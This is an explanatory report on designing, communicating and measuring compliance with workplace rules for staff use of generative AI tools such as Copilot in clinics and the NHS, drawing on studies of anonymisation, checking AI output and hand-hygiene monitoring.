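Removing names can feel like enough to protect privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, varying who received people's conversations, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made people find the sharing more acceptable. Whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference.

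A person can be identifiable without a name. Suppose a receptionist deletes the name, address and date of birth from a letter, which then begins: "This head teacher fell from the church tower during last month's sponsored abseil." Anyone who reads the local paper would know who the patient is. "This patient had a fall last month" would be much safer, but the receptionist has to notice that the job and the abseil identify the patient.

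People find it difficult to recognise what an AI model can infer about a writer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 American adults short texts in the style of online comments. Each text revealed one personal detail about its writer, such as age, job or home city, without stating it. Participants first judged which of eight kinds of detail an AI model could infer. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then told them which detail the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that detail.

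Only 28% of the participants' rewrites stopped the model from inferring personal details about the writer. One text said that people respected the writer more for driving them around, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model could still infer the job. ChatGPT, given the same task, removed the driving altogether, and it succeeded with half of the texts overall. However, a receptionist who pastes a letter into a public chatbot to have it anonymised has already disclosed it.

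Rescriber, a software tool that looks for personal details, did no better than the participants. It found something to remove in 78% of the texts. In those texts, replacing details with placeholders prevented the inference 24% of the time, and substituting more general words prevented it 12% of the time.

Participants most often paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Deleting the clue or making it more general worked better. Wang and colleagues compared the methods in 124 rewrites, chosen so that about half had succeeded. The success rates in that sample, such as 67% for generalising, are therefore too high, but the ranking is still informative.

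The study used invented comments rather than patient letters, and inferring someone's job is not the same as identifying them. But the researchers told participants what to hide, an advantage a receptionist wouldn't have. The study gives employers good reason not to rely on staff to make a text safe for a public chatbot by editing it.

Software can still help people notice obvious identifying details. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), 188 people took part in chatbot interviews about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, some could edit their answers without help, some saw suggestions from an AI that flagged identifying details, and the rest could not edit. The suggestions significantly reduced the personal information in the answers, whereas people who edited without help sometimes added more. For a clinic, removing unnecessary details is a sensible extra precaution when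 using the approved tool, but it doesn't make an unapproved tool safe.

### "Check before you use it"

This rule addresses false output, which the first two rules do not cover. Most people already know that they should check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found that awareness of AI mistakes was high and many reported checking.

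Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was small, and its doctors all came from 13 clinics in one American hospital system, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, but they were qualified and working in their own field.

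Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

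General warnings don't seem to help much. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources also helped, probably because they made checking easier. Few of the studies measured whether people had checked, so it is often unclear why a warning failed.

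A rule that tells staff to check a chatbot's answers should name the source to check them against, because some people otherwise just ask the chatbot again. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 30% of the students' comments about verifying answers described going back to the same model, for example to ask how confident it was. The other 70% described using another source.

The source people use to check an AI's answers can matter more than the effort they put in. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife research. The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers created wrong ones and used them about 30% of the time. They randomly assigned participants to check the answers against the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs,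 or an explanation from another AI.

The last two columns of the table are approximate. They follow from the study's figures for overall accuracy and for how often people accepted an answer.

| Source for checking | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
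| Another AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% |

People who relied on the second AI missed more than half of the errors, although they were just as confident in their judgements as the others. The test was hard because the researchers had told the second AI to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But staff who ask a chatbot why its summary is correct are making a similar request.

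For lists and summaries, judgements were most accurate with the full article, though not significantly more accurate statistically than with the three paragraphs. A few paragraphs can't show everything a summary has left out. Omissions are a problem in patient messages too. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff, in which AI drafts often missed clinical context.

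If a letter contained eight facts and each took 46 seconds to check, the receptionist would also spend about six minutes checking, which may be longer than shortening the letter by hand would take. Someone who knows the letter would be quicker, but the rule should still focus on the facts that could do harm if they were wrong. "Put the original beside the draft, and check every name, date, number and instruction" specifies what to check and where to look, though no experiment has tested that wording.

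### "Say when AI was used"

This rule addresses the hidden use of AI, which readers can't reliably detect. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of AI-written patient messages but only 50% of those written by doctors.

A label gives patients information they may want, but it doesn't correct a wrong date. It also gives the employer little protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

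Staff may also find it hard to decide what counts as using AI. They might label a letter that Copilot drafted but not one in which it corrected the spelling. The national NHS policy avoids this question by requiring its label and disclaimer on everything Copilot generates. A warning that a person still needs to review the text makes sense on a draft for a colleague, but a patient who saw it on a finished letter might reasonably ask why nobody had reviewed it. An employer can put a sentence in the letter template, such as "We used AI to help write this letter, and a member of staff checked it." Staff then don't have to remember the rule, though the sentence is true only if someone has checked the letter.

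### "If unsure, ask"

This rule can cover every kind of mistake, but only when the employee feels unsure. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at spotting what a text revealed, so many people would see no reason to ask. The rule works better if it lists when to ask, such as when a new tool, a child or a complaint is involved.

The rules also need to name one person who can take all questions and pass some on. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance* suggests contacting the information governance team, the data protection officer or the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person responsible for the confidentiality of patient information. Under the national policy, staff contact a helpdesk if Copilot shows them data they shouldn't see. At one NHS trust, Mersey Care (2025) refers questions about clinical uses to its Digital Clinical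 Team. Each may be the right contact for a particular problem, but a receptionist with a patient waiting shouldn't have to work out which one to ask.

Asking helps only if the answer is quick and clear. In the account from Patient Safety Learning, the patient safety manager found that Copilot could see confidential files, and felt that NHS advice was vague and shifted the risk to staff. No experiments seem to have tested this rule for AI tools, so the case for it rests on judgement.

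### A rule for agents

An AI agent can take actions as well as write. Microsoft says NHS trusts will be able to build their own agents, for example to speed up the handling of complaints and freedom of information requests. A sensible short rule is "AI can prepare things, but a person sends, deletes, books or pays", which focuses on actions that are hard to undo.

Most of the evidence for safeguards on AI agents is about safeguards built into software. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested six agents and counted serious errors, such as recording the wrong side of the body. When the only safeguard was a limit on the agents' permissions, 19.4% of test episodes contained a serious error. Fixed rules in the software reduced this to 16.7%, and adding a second AI model as a checker reduced it to 13.2%. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, 65% compared with 60%,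 so errors did not fall just because the agents did less.

Even with every safeguard, about one episode in eight contained a serious error, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the final step. But the study did not test human approval, and the experiments on checking suggest that people will approve many mistakes. The rule achieves very little if an agent prepares 60 text messages and a receptionist approves them all with one click, so the receptionist should see each recipient and message first.

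Default settings can protect people who forget the rule. Under the NHS's *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), agents may not use patient data or clinical records, and the shared system blocks agents from starting work on their own unless an organisation obtains an exception. Anyone who is shown data they should not see must stop using the agent and tell a local administrator. The administrator can then follow the longer reporting procedure, which frontline staff don't need to know.

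### Three official texts compared

Official guidance varies in how many decisions it leaves to staff. Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to rewrite an internal letter about parking that names nobody. The table counts the separate questions the employee has to settle under three texts. These include the USC policy, which has a grid of data types and tools, and the July 2025 version of the NHS *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy*.

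| Text | Form | Before entering the text | Before using the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC | Grid of eight boxes, with a policy behind it | 2 | 2 |
| NHS, July 2025 | 12 bulleted rules | 3 | 6 |
| Australian Government | 3 principles with 9 practices | 4 | 5 |

At USC, the employee identifies the type of data and the kind of tool, and later checks that the output is accurate and complete. Under the NHS policy, the employee checks before entering text whether the device and account are right, whether the task is clinical and whether the text contains sensitive details. Afterwards, the employee has to look for inaccuracies, bias, confidential information and offensive content, and consider copyright and any legal or material effect on a person. The Australian employee first has to know whether the tool is public, then consider the text's security classification, personal information and copyright.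 Once there is an output, the employee has to consider its accuracy, fairness and bias, who makes the final decision, and public trust. Another reader might count one or two more or fewer checks.

USC's grid can be short because the university has already decided which combinations of data and tool are acceptable. But two of the university's four questions concern the output, which the grid doesn't mention. An employee who remembers only the grid could put the right data into the right tool and then send out a mistake. The grid also depends on people knowing whether a document is "internal" or "confidential", a kind of judgement that official classifiers often got wrong in the American audits.

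All three texts also send readers to other rules. USC's grid mentions other university policies and department rules, the NHS policy refers to local policies, and the Australian guidance tells staff to follow their own agency's policy first. In the restaurant study, rules with many connections to other rules were broken more often. Even a single sentence can refer readers to several other rules. In one sentence, Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Responsible use of M365 Copilot* tells staff to use Copilot "with caution" and to follow national guidelines as well as the relevant confidentiality and security policies.

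Australia's Department of Finance has a rule similar to USC's. The department says its staff may use Microsoft 365 Copilot with information classified up to "Protected", but may put only unclassified information, and nothing personal or sensitive, into public tools. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* points out that the tool staff may use depends on the classification of the data, not the task. This rule is simple, but it isn't enough for a clinic, because Copilot might be a safe place for a patient's details and still be the wrong tool for deciding what the patient needs to know about a drug.

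The Australian and English guidance separates advice for different readers. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* gives agencies longer advice on matters that ordinary staff can ignore. NHS England's guidance has separate parts for patients, health workers and information governance specialists.

### A worked example for a clinic

An invented clinic has bought the enterprise version of Copilot. Its data protection officer has approved it for administrative letters that include patients' details. (A clinic bound by a ban like Liverpool's would need different rules.) All staff learn four:

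1. For work, use only Copilot, signed in to your clinic account.
2. Put the original beside the draft, and check every name, date, number and instruction.
3. AI can prepare things, but a person sends, deletes, books or pays.
4. If the job isn't on the card, ask Sam Reid (extension 214) before you start.

The card is a one-page table beside each computer, so nobody has to memorise it.

| Job | Use Copilot? | Check against, or ask |
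|---|---|---|
| Public information, such as opening hours | Yes | The clinic's website |
| Appointment letters | Yes, but paste in only what the letter needs | The booking system |
| Minutes of routine meetings | Yes, if everyone present agrees | Your own notes |
| Anything about results, medicines or treatment | No | The duty nurse |
| Complaints, staff matters and child protection | No | Sam Reid |
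| AI agents | Only those on the clinic's list, and never with patient records | Sam Reid |

A detailed policy supports the card. It covers definitions, approved settings, exceptions, how to report incidents and the consequences of breaking the rules. Sam Reid and a deputy know it well, and everyone else can look things up in it. For an appointment letter, the receptionist has to check whether the job is on the card, whether the account is right, and whether the draft matches the booking.

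The table shows how the rules deal with five cases.

| Case | What the rules say | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist rewrites an appointment letter in plain English | The card allows it | The receptionist finds a wrong time in the draft, corrects it and sends the letter |
| A colleague removes the name from an appointment letter and wants to paste it into a free chatbot | Rule 1 forbids it, with or without the name | The colleague uses Copilot instead |
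| A receptionist shortens a consultant's letter about new tablets | The four rules seem to allow it, but the card forbids it | The receptionist goes ahead from memory, and a nurse finds a mistake |
| An agent offers to text patients who missed appointments and cancel their next ones | Rule 3 and the card both forbid it | Staff contact the patients through the usual system |
| A social worker wants an AI translation of a child protection interview | The card says no | Sam Reid looks up the procedure and books an interpreter |

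In the third case, following the short rules leads to the wrong answer. The receptionist uses the right account and compares the two letters side by side. The names, dates and doses match, but Copilot has left out a sentence telling the patient to stop taking the old tablets. The receptionist notices but assumes the patient already knows. A shorter letter has to leave something out, so staff can't use rule 2 to decide whether this sentence matters. That is a clinical judgement, which is why the card tells staff to send such letters to the duty nurse.

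The clinic's letter system holds every letter that mentions a medicine until a nurse approves it, whoever wrote it. The nurse checks the letter against a list of the medicine changes in the consultant's original, sees that one is missing and stops the letter. This second check doesn't depend on the receptionist remembering the card. It could still fail, as the doctors in the simulation showed, but an omission is easier to spot with the list than by rereading the draft.

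Sam Reid then adds "and never for treatment advice" to rule 1. The addition gives staff one more thing to remember, but it is justified because the mistake could have seriously harmed someone. For a minor error, such as leaving out a sentence about parking, it would have been better to leave the rule unchanged.

Experiments on AI output support checking against the original instead of another AI's explanation, and the inference study supports not treating a letter as safe just because the name is gone. The evidence for the precise wording, the card beside the computer and the automatic hold is indirect and comes from hand-rubbing, editing and email warnings. The other choices are judgements, including the number of rules, the line between appointment letters and treatment, the single contact and the rule for agents. The clinic can't know whether the rules work as a set until it measures what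 staff do.

### Where detail is worth having

The detailed policy is most useful for rare tasks that could do great harm. In the Victorian case, the report for the court listed a doll among the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided, although child protection staff had heard that the father used it for sexual purposes. The mistake made the parents look better than they were, but it did not change the outcome. A review of the worker's wider unit found 100 cases from one year with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT.

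OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection workers not to use such tools at all. Frontline staff could follow that rule from one sentence, but the department needed much more detail to carry out the order. The order names the products to block, sets deadlines, and requires regular searches for new products and four progress reports over two years.

Specialists also need to know what would make a forbidden use acceptable. Mersey Care tells staff not to use Copilot to summarise clinical content. It adds that any AI tool that does this counts as a medical device and needs a clinical safety assessment, a data protection assessment and compliance with medical device rules. A receptionist only needs to know about the ban, but the team choosing a tool for doctors also needs to know these requirements.

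Detail can make discipline fairer too. Under USC's policy, any disciplinary action will take into account how severe the violation was and whether it was intentional. An employee who pastes a record into an AI tool by accident can then be treated differently from one who does it every day after a warning. The clinic's four rules don't make this distinction, so Sam Reid should use the full policy before anyone faces a penalty. If the short rules and the policy conflict, it would be unfair to punish someone for following the version they had been taught.

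Tools change, and knowing the reasons behind a rule helps people decide whether it still applies. NHS England warns that AI models can gain new functions unintentionally, so organisations should keep monitoring how staff use them. Rules change too. In July 2025 the national NHS policy banned staff from entering personal or health information into Copilot, but the 2026 version allows sensitive information under certain conditions. A receptionist who learned the 2025 rule thoroughly might now be refusing to do permitted work. The old ban was also hard to reconcile with other plans for Copilot. An earlier NHS England page suggested using it to write to a patient about an appointment, and Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* reports that NHS England expects Copilot to help medical secretaries draft patient letters.

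### Who updates the rules, and when

One person should be responsible for the short rules, the card and the policy, so that all three change together. In the clinic this is Sam Reid, who agrees changes with the data protection officer, the IT manager and, for changes related to treatment, a senior nurse. Sam also needs to hear from frontline staff, who will be the first to know if a rule has become impossible to follow.

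The card should be reviewed immediately if a supplier adds a feature or changes its settings, national policy changes, or an incident shows that a rule gave the wrong answer. Repeated questions should also prompt a review. If three people ask in a month whether they can use Copilot for referral letters, the card should include the answer. A review every three months would catch changes that nobody reported, though the interval is a matter of judgement.

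Official guidance has needed revising about as often. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency updated its interim guidance on generative AI four months after publishing it, adding "golden rules" and clarifying its principles (DTA, 2023). The agency's new guidance for a non-technical audience reduced the main ideas to three principles (DTA, 2025). The Department of Finance produced two versions of its guidance in consecutive months of 2026.

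The four rules should change less often than the card, because people have to unlearn the old version. When Sam changes a rule, staff need to hear what is different and why, and someone has to remove the old cards. Old web pages need removing too. NHS England stopped updating the site that held its earlier Copilot guidance on 31 March 2026 and edited the guidance at its new address in May, so a bookmark could still lead staff to the old text. A date on each card shows a receptionist which version is on the desk.

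## Measuring whether staff follow AI rules

The clinic now has four rules, a card and a policy, but Sam Reid doesn't know how often staff follow them. Suppose the clinic's records show nine breaches in March. To judge that number, Reid would need to know how often staff used AI that month, because nine breaches would be a good result in 3,000 uses but a bad one in 20.

### What to count

Compliance is the share of opportunities to follow a rule that staff take, so the clinic has to count opportunities as well as breaches. Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) counted both for hand hygiene in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*. In one phase of the study, observers counted 1,001 opportunities. Staff cleaned their hands on 564 of them, a compliance rate of 56.3%.

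The clinic can do the same for its rule on data entry (use only Copilot, signed in to your clinic account) and its rule on checking (put the original beside the draft):

**Data entry = times staff put work text into Copilot on a clinic account ÷ times they put work text into any AI tool**

**Checking = AI drafts that staff compared with the original before sending ÷ AI drafts that they sent**

Letters that staff type by hand don't count in either formula, because neither rule applies to them. The clinic also has to decide in advance how to count a half-finished check, such as when a receptionist compares the dates but not the numbers.

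The first denominator is partly unknown because the clinic can't log chatbot use on personal phones. Suppose the clinic's logs show 450 uses of Copilot and 50 of other chatbots, a compliance rate of 90%. If staff also pasted work text into chatbots on their phones 100 times, the true rate is 450 out of 600, or 75%. If the clinic then blocks other chatbots and staff move all 50 uses to their phones, the recorded rate rises to 100% while the true rate stays at 75%. The clinic should therefore describe its figure as compliance on clinic devices.

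Rates of AI use can differ greatly depending on whether you count people or occasions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 paid research participants on Prolific, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of the studies they had completed. Of these participants, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but they had used it for 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Only 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers usually didn't know whether a study allowed AI, so these figures measure AI use rather than rule-breaking. If breaches at work are as concentrated, talking to a few people could achieve more than retraining everyone.

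### The effect of being watched

The observer effect, also called the Hawthorne effect, can distort compliance rates badly. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured it at a hospital in Taiwan. Thirty-eight observers, mostly nurses, watched staff openly. Another 93, mostly medical students, watched secretly during their ward rounds and memorised what they saw as short codes until they could write it down. The researchers then paired open and secret observations, matched by type of job, department, location and time of day.

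| Group | Pairs | Open observation | Hidden observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,047 | 78% | 55% |
| Nurses | 2,105 | 84% | 54% |
| Doctors | 619 | 68% | 57% |
| Intensive care | 880 | 81% | 69% |
| Outpatient clinics | 133 | 65% | 24% |

Nurses did much better than doctors under open observation, but slightly worse under hidden observation. A manager who had only the open figures would probably have sent the wrong group for training. Part of the gap between the open and hidden results may come from the observers, since nurses may judge colleagues more kindly than students do. However, both groups of observers took nearly the same training and test.

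In São Paulo, Casaroto and colleagues later compared human observers with an electronic system that used an infrared camera and sensors in the hand-rub dispensers. The observers recorded 64.7% compliance, and the system recorded 70.6% during the same periods. When no observer was present, the system recorded 40.3% compliance across 26,421 opportunities.

The observers were checking hand hygiene but, as far as they knew, staff never found out. If asked, the observers said they were looking for problems that needed correcting. Even so, their presence alone may have changed behaviour. The low figure also covers the whole day and night, whereas the observers came for about 15 minutes at a time, so some of the difference could be due to the time of day. The study used only two rooms, and the equipment often broke down during testing.

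*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* (Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues, 2022) reports that compliance in an Israeli intensive care unit was about 64% under open observation and about 42% by closed-circuit camera, even though staff knew that somemight be checking by camera. So telling staff that they might be monitored doesn't necessarily make them behave as they would with an observer beside them.

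If Sam Reid watches a receptionist for an afternoon, the receptionist will almost certainly compare each draft with the original. Sam will learn whether the receptionist knows how to check a letter, but very little about how often they do it when nobody is watching.

### What each kind of observation is good for

American guidance makes the same distinction. Glowicz, Landon and colleagues (2023), in *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, the 2022 update of advice for hospitals, recommend open observation to examine technique and to correct mistakes on the spot during risky procedures. They advise against using it to calculate compliance rates in routine care.

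Hidden observation reduces the bias, but staff may recognise the observer, and observers may visit some shifts or areas too often. The guidance suggests short, unannounced sessions of up to 15 minutes. Automatic systems cover every shift and record far more opportunities, but their accuracy varies, and some count only how often people use a dispenser. Remote video lets an independent person observe, though the camera's view is limited and patients may need to consent.

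Patients can also report on compliance. One outpatient clinic gave patients a one-question card asking whether the clinician had cleaned their hands before touching the patient. More than three-quarters returned it, and their answers agreed with a nurse's audit 87% of the time. Measuring how much hand rub a hospital uses is less informative, since the hospital often can't link the total to a particular ward. The guidance also tells hospitals to check that dispensers are full and working, and says that no single method is likely to meet every need.

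This suggests sitting beside staff to teach them the AI rules, and using logs to estimate how often they comply. The clinic's equivalent of checking the dispensers is checking that Copilot opens at every desk and that the card is still there.

### Eight methods for AI rules

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test | Whether staff can state the rule | Whether they follow it | Very low |
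| Scenario test | Whether staff recognise a case that the rule covers | What they do when busy | Low |
| Self-report | Use on any device, and the reasons for it | Breaches that people hide, forget or never noticed | Low if anonymous |
| Network and tool logs | Which tools staff used on work devices, and how often | Personal phones, and often what the text contained | Moderate, but high if someone reads the prompts |
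| Data-loss prevention alerts | Text that fits a pattern, such as an NHS number | Identifying details with no fixed pattern | High, because software scans what staff write |
| Audit of finished work | Errors that got through | Whether anyone checked, and which tool they used | Low for staff, but auditors read patients' letters |
| Planted errors | Whether staff catch errors of a known kind | Errors unlike the planted ones | Moderate, because it tests people without warning |
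| Incident reports | What went wrong and how | Anything nobody noticed or admitted | Low, unless reports name the person |

### Asking staff

A recall test should cover only what the rule is. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of 11 teams in a software organisation, combined knowledge and behaviour in one survey question. The question was whether participants knew of any policy on AI tools and data, and the possible answers were "Yes, and follows it", "Aware but unclear on details" and "Not aware of any policy". Someone who knew the policy well but ignored it had no accurate answer to choose. Separate questions about knowing the policy and following it would have avoided this.

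Scenario tests are better at finding out whether staff can apply a rule, but people are poor at predicting what they will do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy" or to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but when people did the tasks, 54% used it for the first and more than 21% for the second. This gap between prediction and behaviour was more common for easy tasks than for difficult ones. A receptionist could therefore honestly say in a quiz that they would never use a chatbot for a two-line reply, and later use one for exactly that.

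People may hide what they did when asked about it later. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but their answers about their peers suggested that about 90% did. In a second survey, students attributed the gap largely to shame and worries about seeming less competent. The true figure could be well below 90%, because students are partly guessing what others do.

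Memory is also unreliable. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat records. Having the chatbot make a decision for them ranked third in their accounts but first in the records. After seeing the analysis of their chats, 92% agreed that it was accurate.

### A list experiment

Employers can ask about rule-breaking without finding out who did it. In this invented example, an employer randomly divides its staff into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements about the past month:

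- I ate lunch at my desk.
- I worked on a Saturday.
- I changed my password.
- I walked to work.

One group sees four statements, and a second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I entered client data into an unapproved tool". Each person reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones. The average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second.

Because the employer formed the groups at random, the four harmless statements should be true equally often in both. The extra 0.4 must come from the fifth statement, which adds one to a person's count only if they entered client data. An average increase of 0.4 therefore means that 40% of staff did so.

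*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this method assumes the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report the total truthfully. Both assumptions can fail. A nervous employee might see the fifth statement and answer "one" to be safe. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of techniques for getting more honest answers, warns that these techniques sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

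The harmless statements need to be chosen with some care, because an employee for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals the secret. The list should include something that few people do and something that most people do, so that very few employees reach the maximum.

The method also needs a lot of people, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 100 give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the 40% could be anything from 12% to 68%. Asking the same 200 people directly would give a margin of about 7 points, but the estimate itself may be too low. A clinic is much too small for a list experiment, but a large hospital group could run one.

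Sehgal and colleagues ran a list experiment in July 2026. They asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers answered two lists each, one of which included a statement about using AI in this way. The lists gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a range of 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that anonymity made people more honest.

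Even 14.2% looks low compared with the ChatGPT records. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT every week. If 68.4% of them had used it for a study, as in the donated histories, the figure for all workers would be at least 43%. The people who donated their histories may not be typical, but forgetting could explain much of the gap. A list experiment makes it safer to admit something but doesn't help people remember it. The donors had completed about 1,700 submissions each on average, and someone who used ChatGPT for one of them three years ago may not remember.

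### Logs and alerts

Logs of AI use don't depend on staff remembering or honestly reporting what they did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an AI assistant suggested replies for customer service staff. The researchers could tell which replies staff sent unchanged and which they edited first. Unchanged replies became steadily more common during the experiment, while edited ones stayed at about the same level.

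A clinic could count unchanged letters in the same way, but the figure would be hard to interpret, because an increase might mean that staff had stopped reading the letters or that the drafts had improved. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients commonly use edit distance, a measure of how much someone changed a draft. This measure has a similar problem, because a receptionist who replaces "Dear" with "Hello" and reads no further has a higher edit distance than one who checks every fact and finds nothing to correct.

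The time between opening a draft and sending it may be more useful. Nobody can compare a full-page letter with the original in four seconds, so a receptionist who sends one that quickly has almost certainly broken the rule. A longer gap doesn't show that the receptionist checked the letter, because they may have been on the phone.

Monitoring software on work computers can also look for unapproved tools. Canale and Soulis tested a program that looks for AI agents on a Windows computer. It detected all 12 test agents in most runs and didn't flag any of nine ordinary programs. The scans ran seconds after the agents started, which made detection easier. About one scan in three detected an agent that connected to its AI service only occasionally, and a scan can miss a short-lived agent.

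The program can show that an AI tool is running, but it doesn't read what people type, so it can't show whether someone entered a patient's name. It also can't show whether anyone was using the tool at the time.

Data-loss prevention software examines the text and raises an alert when apparently confidential information is about to leave the organisation. But the number of alerts doesn't account for how much staff use chatbots. If alerts double from 20 to 40 a month while chatbot use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. The number also changes when someone adjusts the software's settings.

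### Legal limits on monitoring

Monitoring staff means processing their personal data. Canale and Soulis discuss the rules in the European Union and France, which are among the strictest. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis, typically its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. Public authorities can't rely on that basis when performing their tasks, so a public hospital may need another. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees aren't really free to refuse.

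The employer may collect only what it needs for its purpose and must tell staff what it collects. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to their rights, the employer must also assess its impact, including whether it is necessary and proportionate. Even a record of tool names alone can become intrusive, because hourly scans add up to a timeline of when someone was working with an AI agent. The employer should therefore also decide how long to keep the results and who may see them.

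In France, employers must tell employees about any device that collects information about them before using it. Companies with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before they introduce monitoring. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do. The details differ elsewhere, and an English clinic comes under the UK GDPR, so Sam Reid should ask the data protection officer before starting any monitoring.

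These rules largely exclude secret observation, which produced the lower figures in Taiwan. But the clinic can tell everyone that it checks a random sample of log entries each month, without saying which ones, and report only team totals. The Israeli camera figures suggest such a notice needn't distort the results.

### Auditing finished work

An audit usually covers a small part of the work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. A sample of that size can be enough if it is random. If people choose which of their own notes to evaluate, they may avoid the ones they wrote in a hurry.

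An audit's result can depend more on the instructions given to auditors than on the quality of the work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited notes by three such products, using AI models as reviewers. They had the same model judge the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions to reject any error it could reasonably argue against, and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one confirmed error.

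Human auditors might not vary this much, but a clinic that audits letters from before and after it introduced its card should use the same written standard for both sets. It should also mix the two sets and remove their dates, so that the auditor can't tell which letters came later.

A finished letter also can't show whether anyone checked it, because a careful receptionist and a careless one would both send a correct AI draft unchanged. The clinic should keep the original drafts to compare with the letters sent. If ten drafts in a sample contained an error and four went out with the error still in them, staff corrected six out of ten.

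### Planting errors

Errors in real AI drafts may be too rare to measure how well staff catch them, so an employer could add some. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar airport system, compulsory in many countries, that inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A security officer who spots the image learns immediately that it was a test. Officers with low monthly scores must take more training.

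In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose planting errors in AI-drafted notes to teach and test trainee doctors. They say no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign. The simulation with 20 qualified doctors used much the same method, and most of them missed errors in AI-drafted replies.

The main advantage of planted errors is that they test whether people's checks actually catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, which sometimes produced faulty work that gave no sign of a problem. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. Many had checked the work, but only in a general way that could not have revealed the faults.

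Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. In a later experiment with two target letters, students' improvement at finding each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A clinic that plants wrong dates may therefore get a higher score than it would on an ordinary day, and may also teach staff to look for dates and overlook a missing sentence about tablets.

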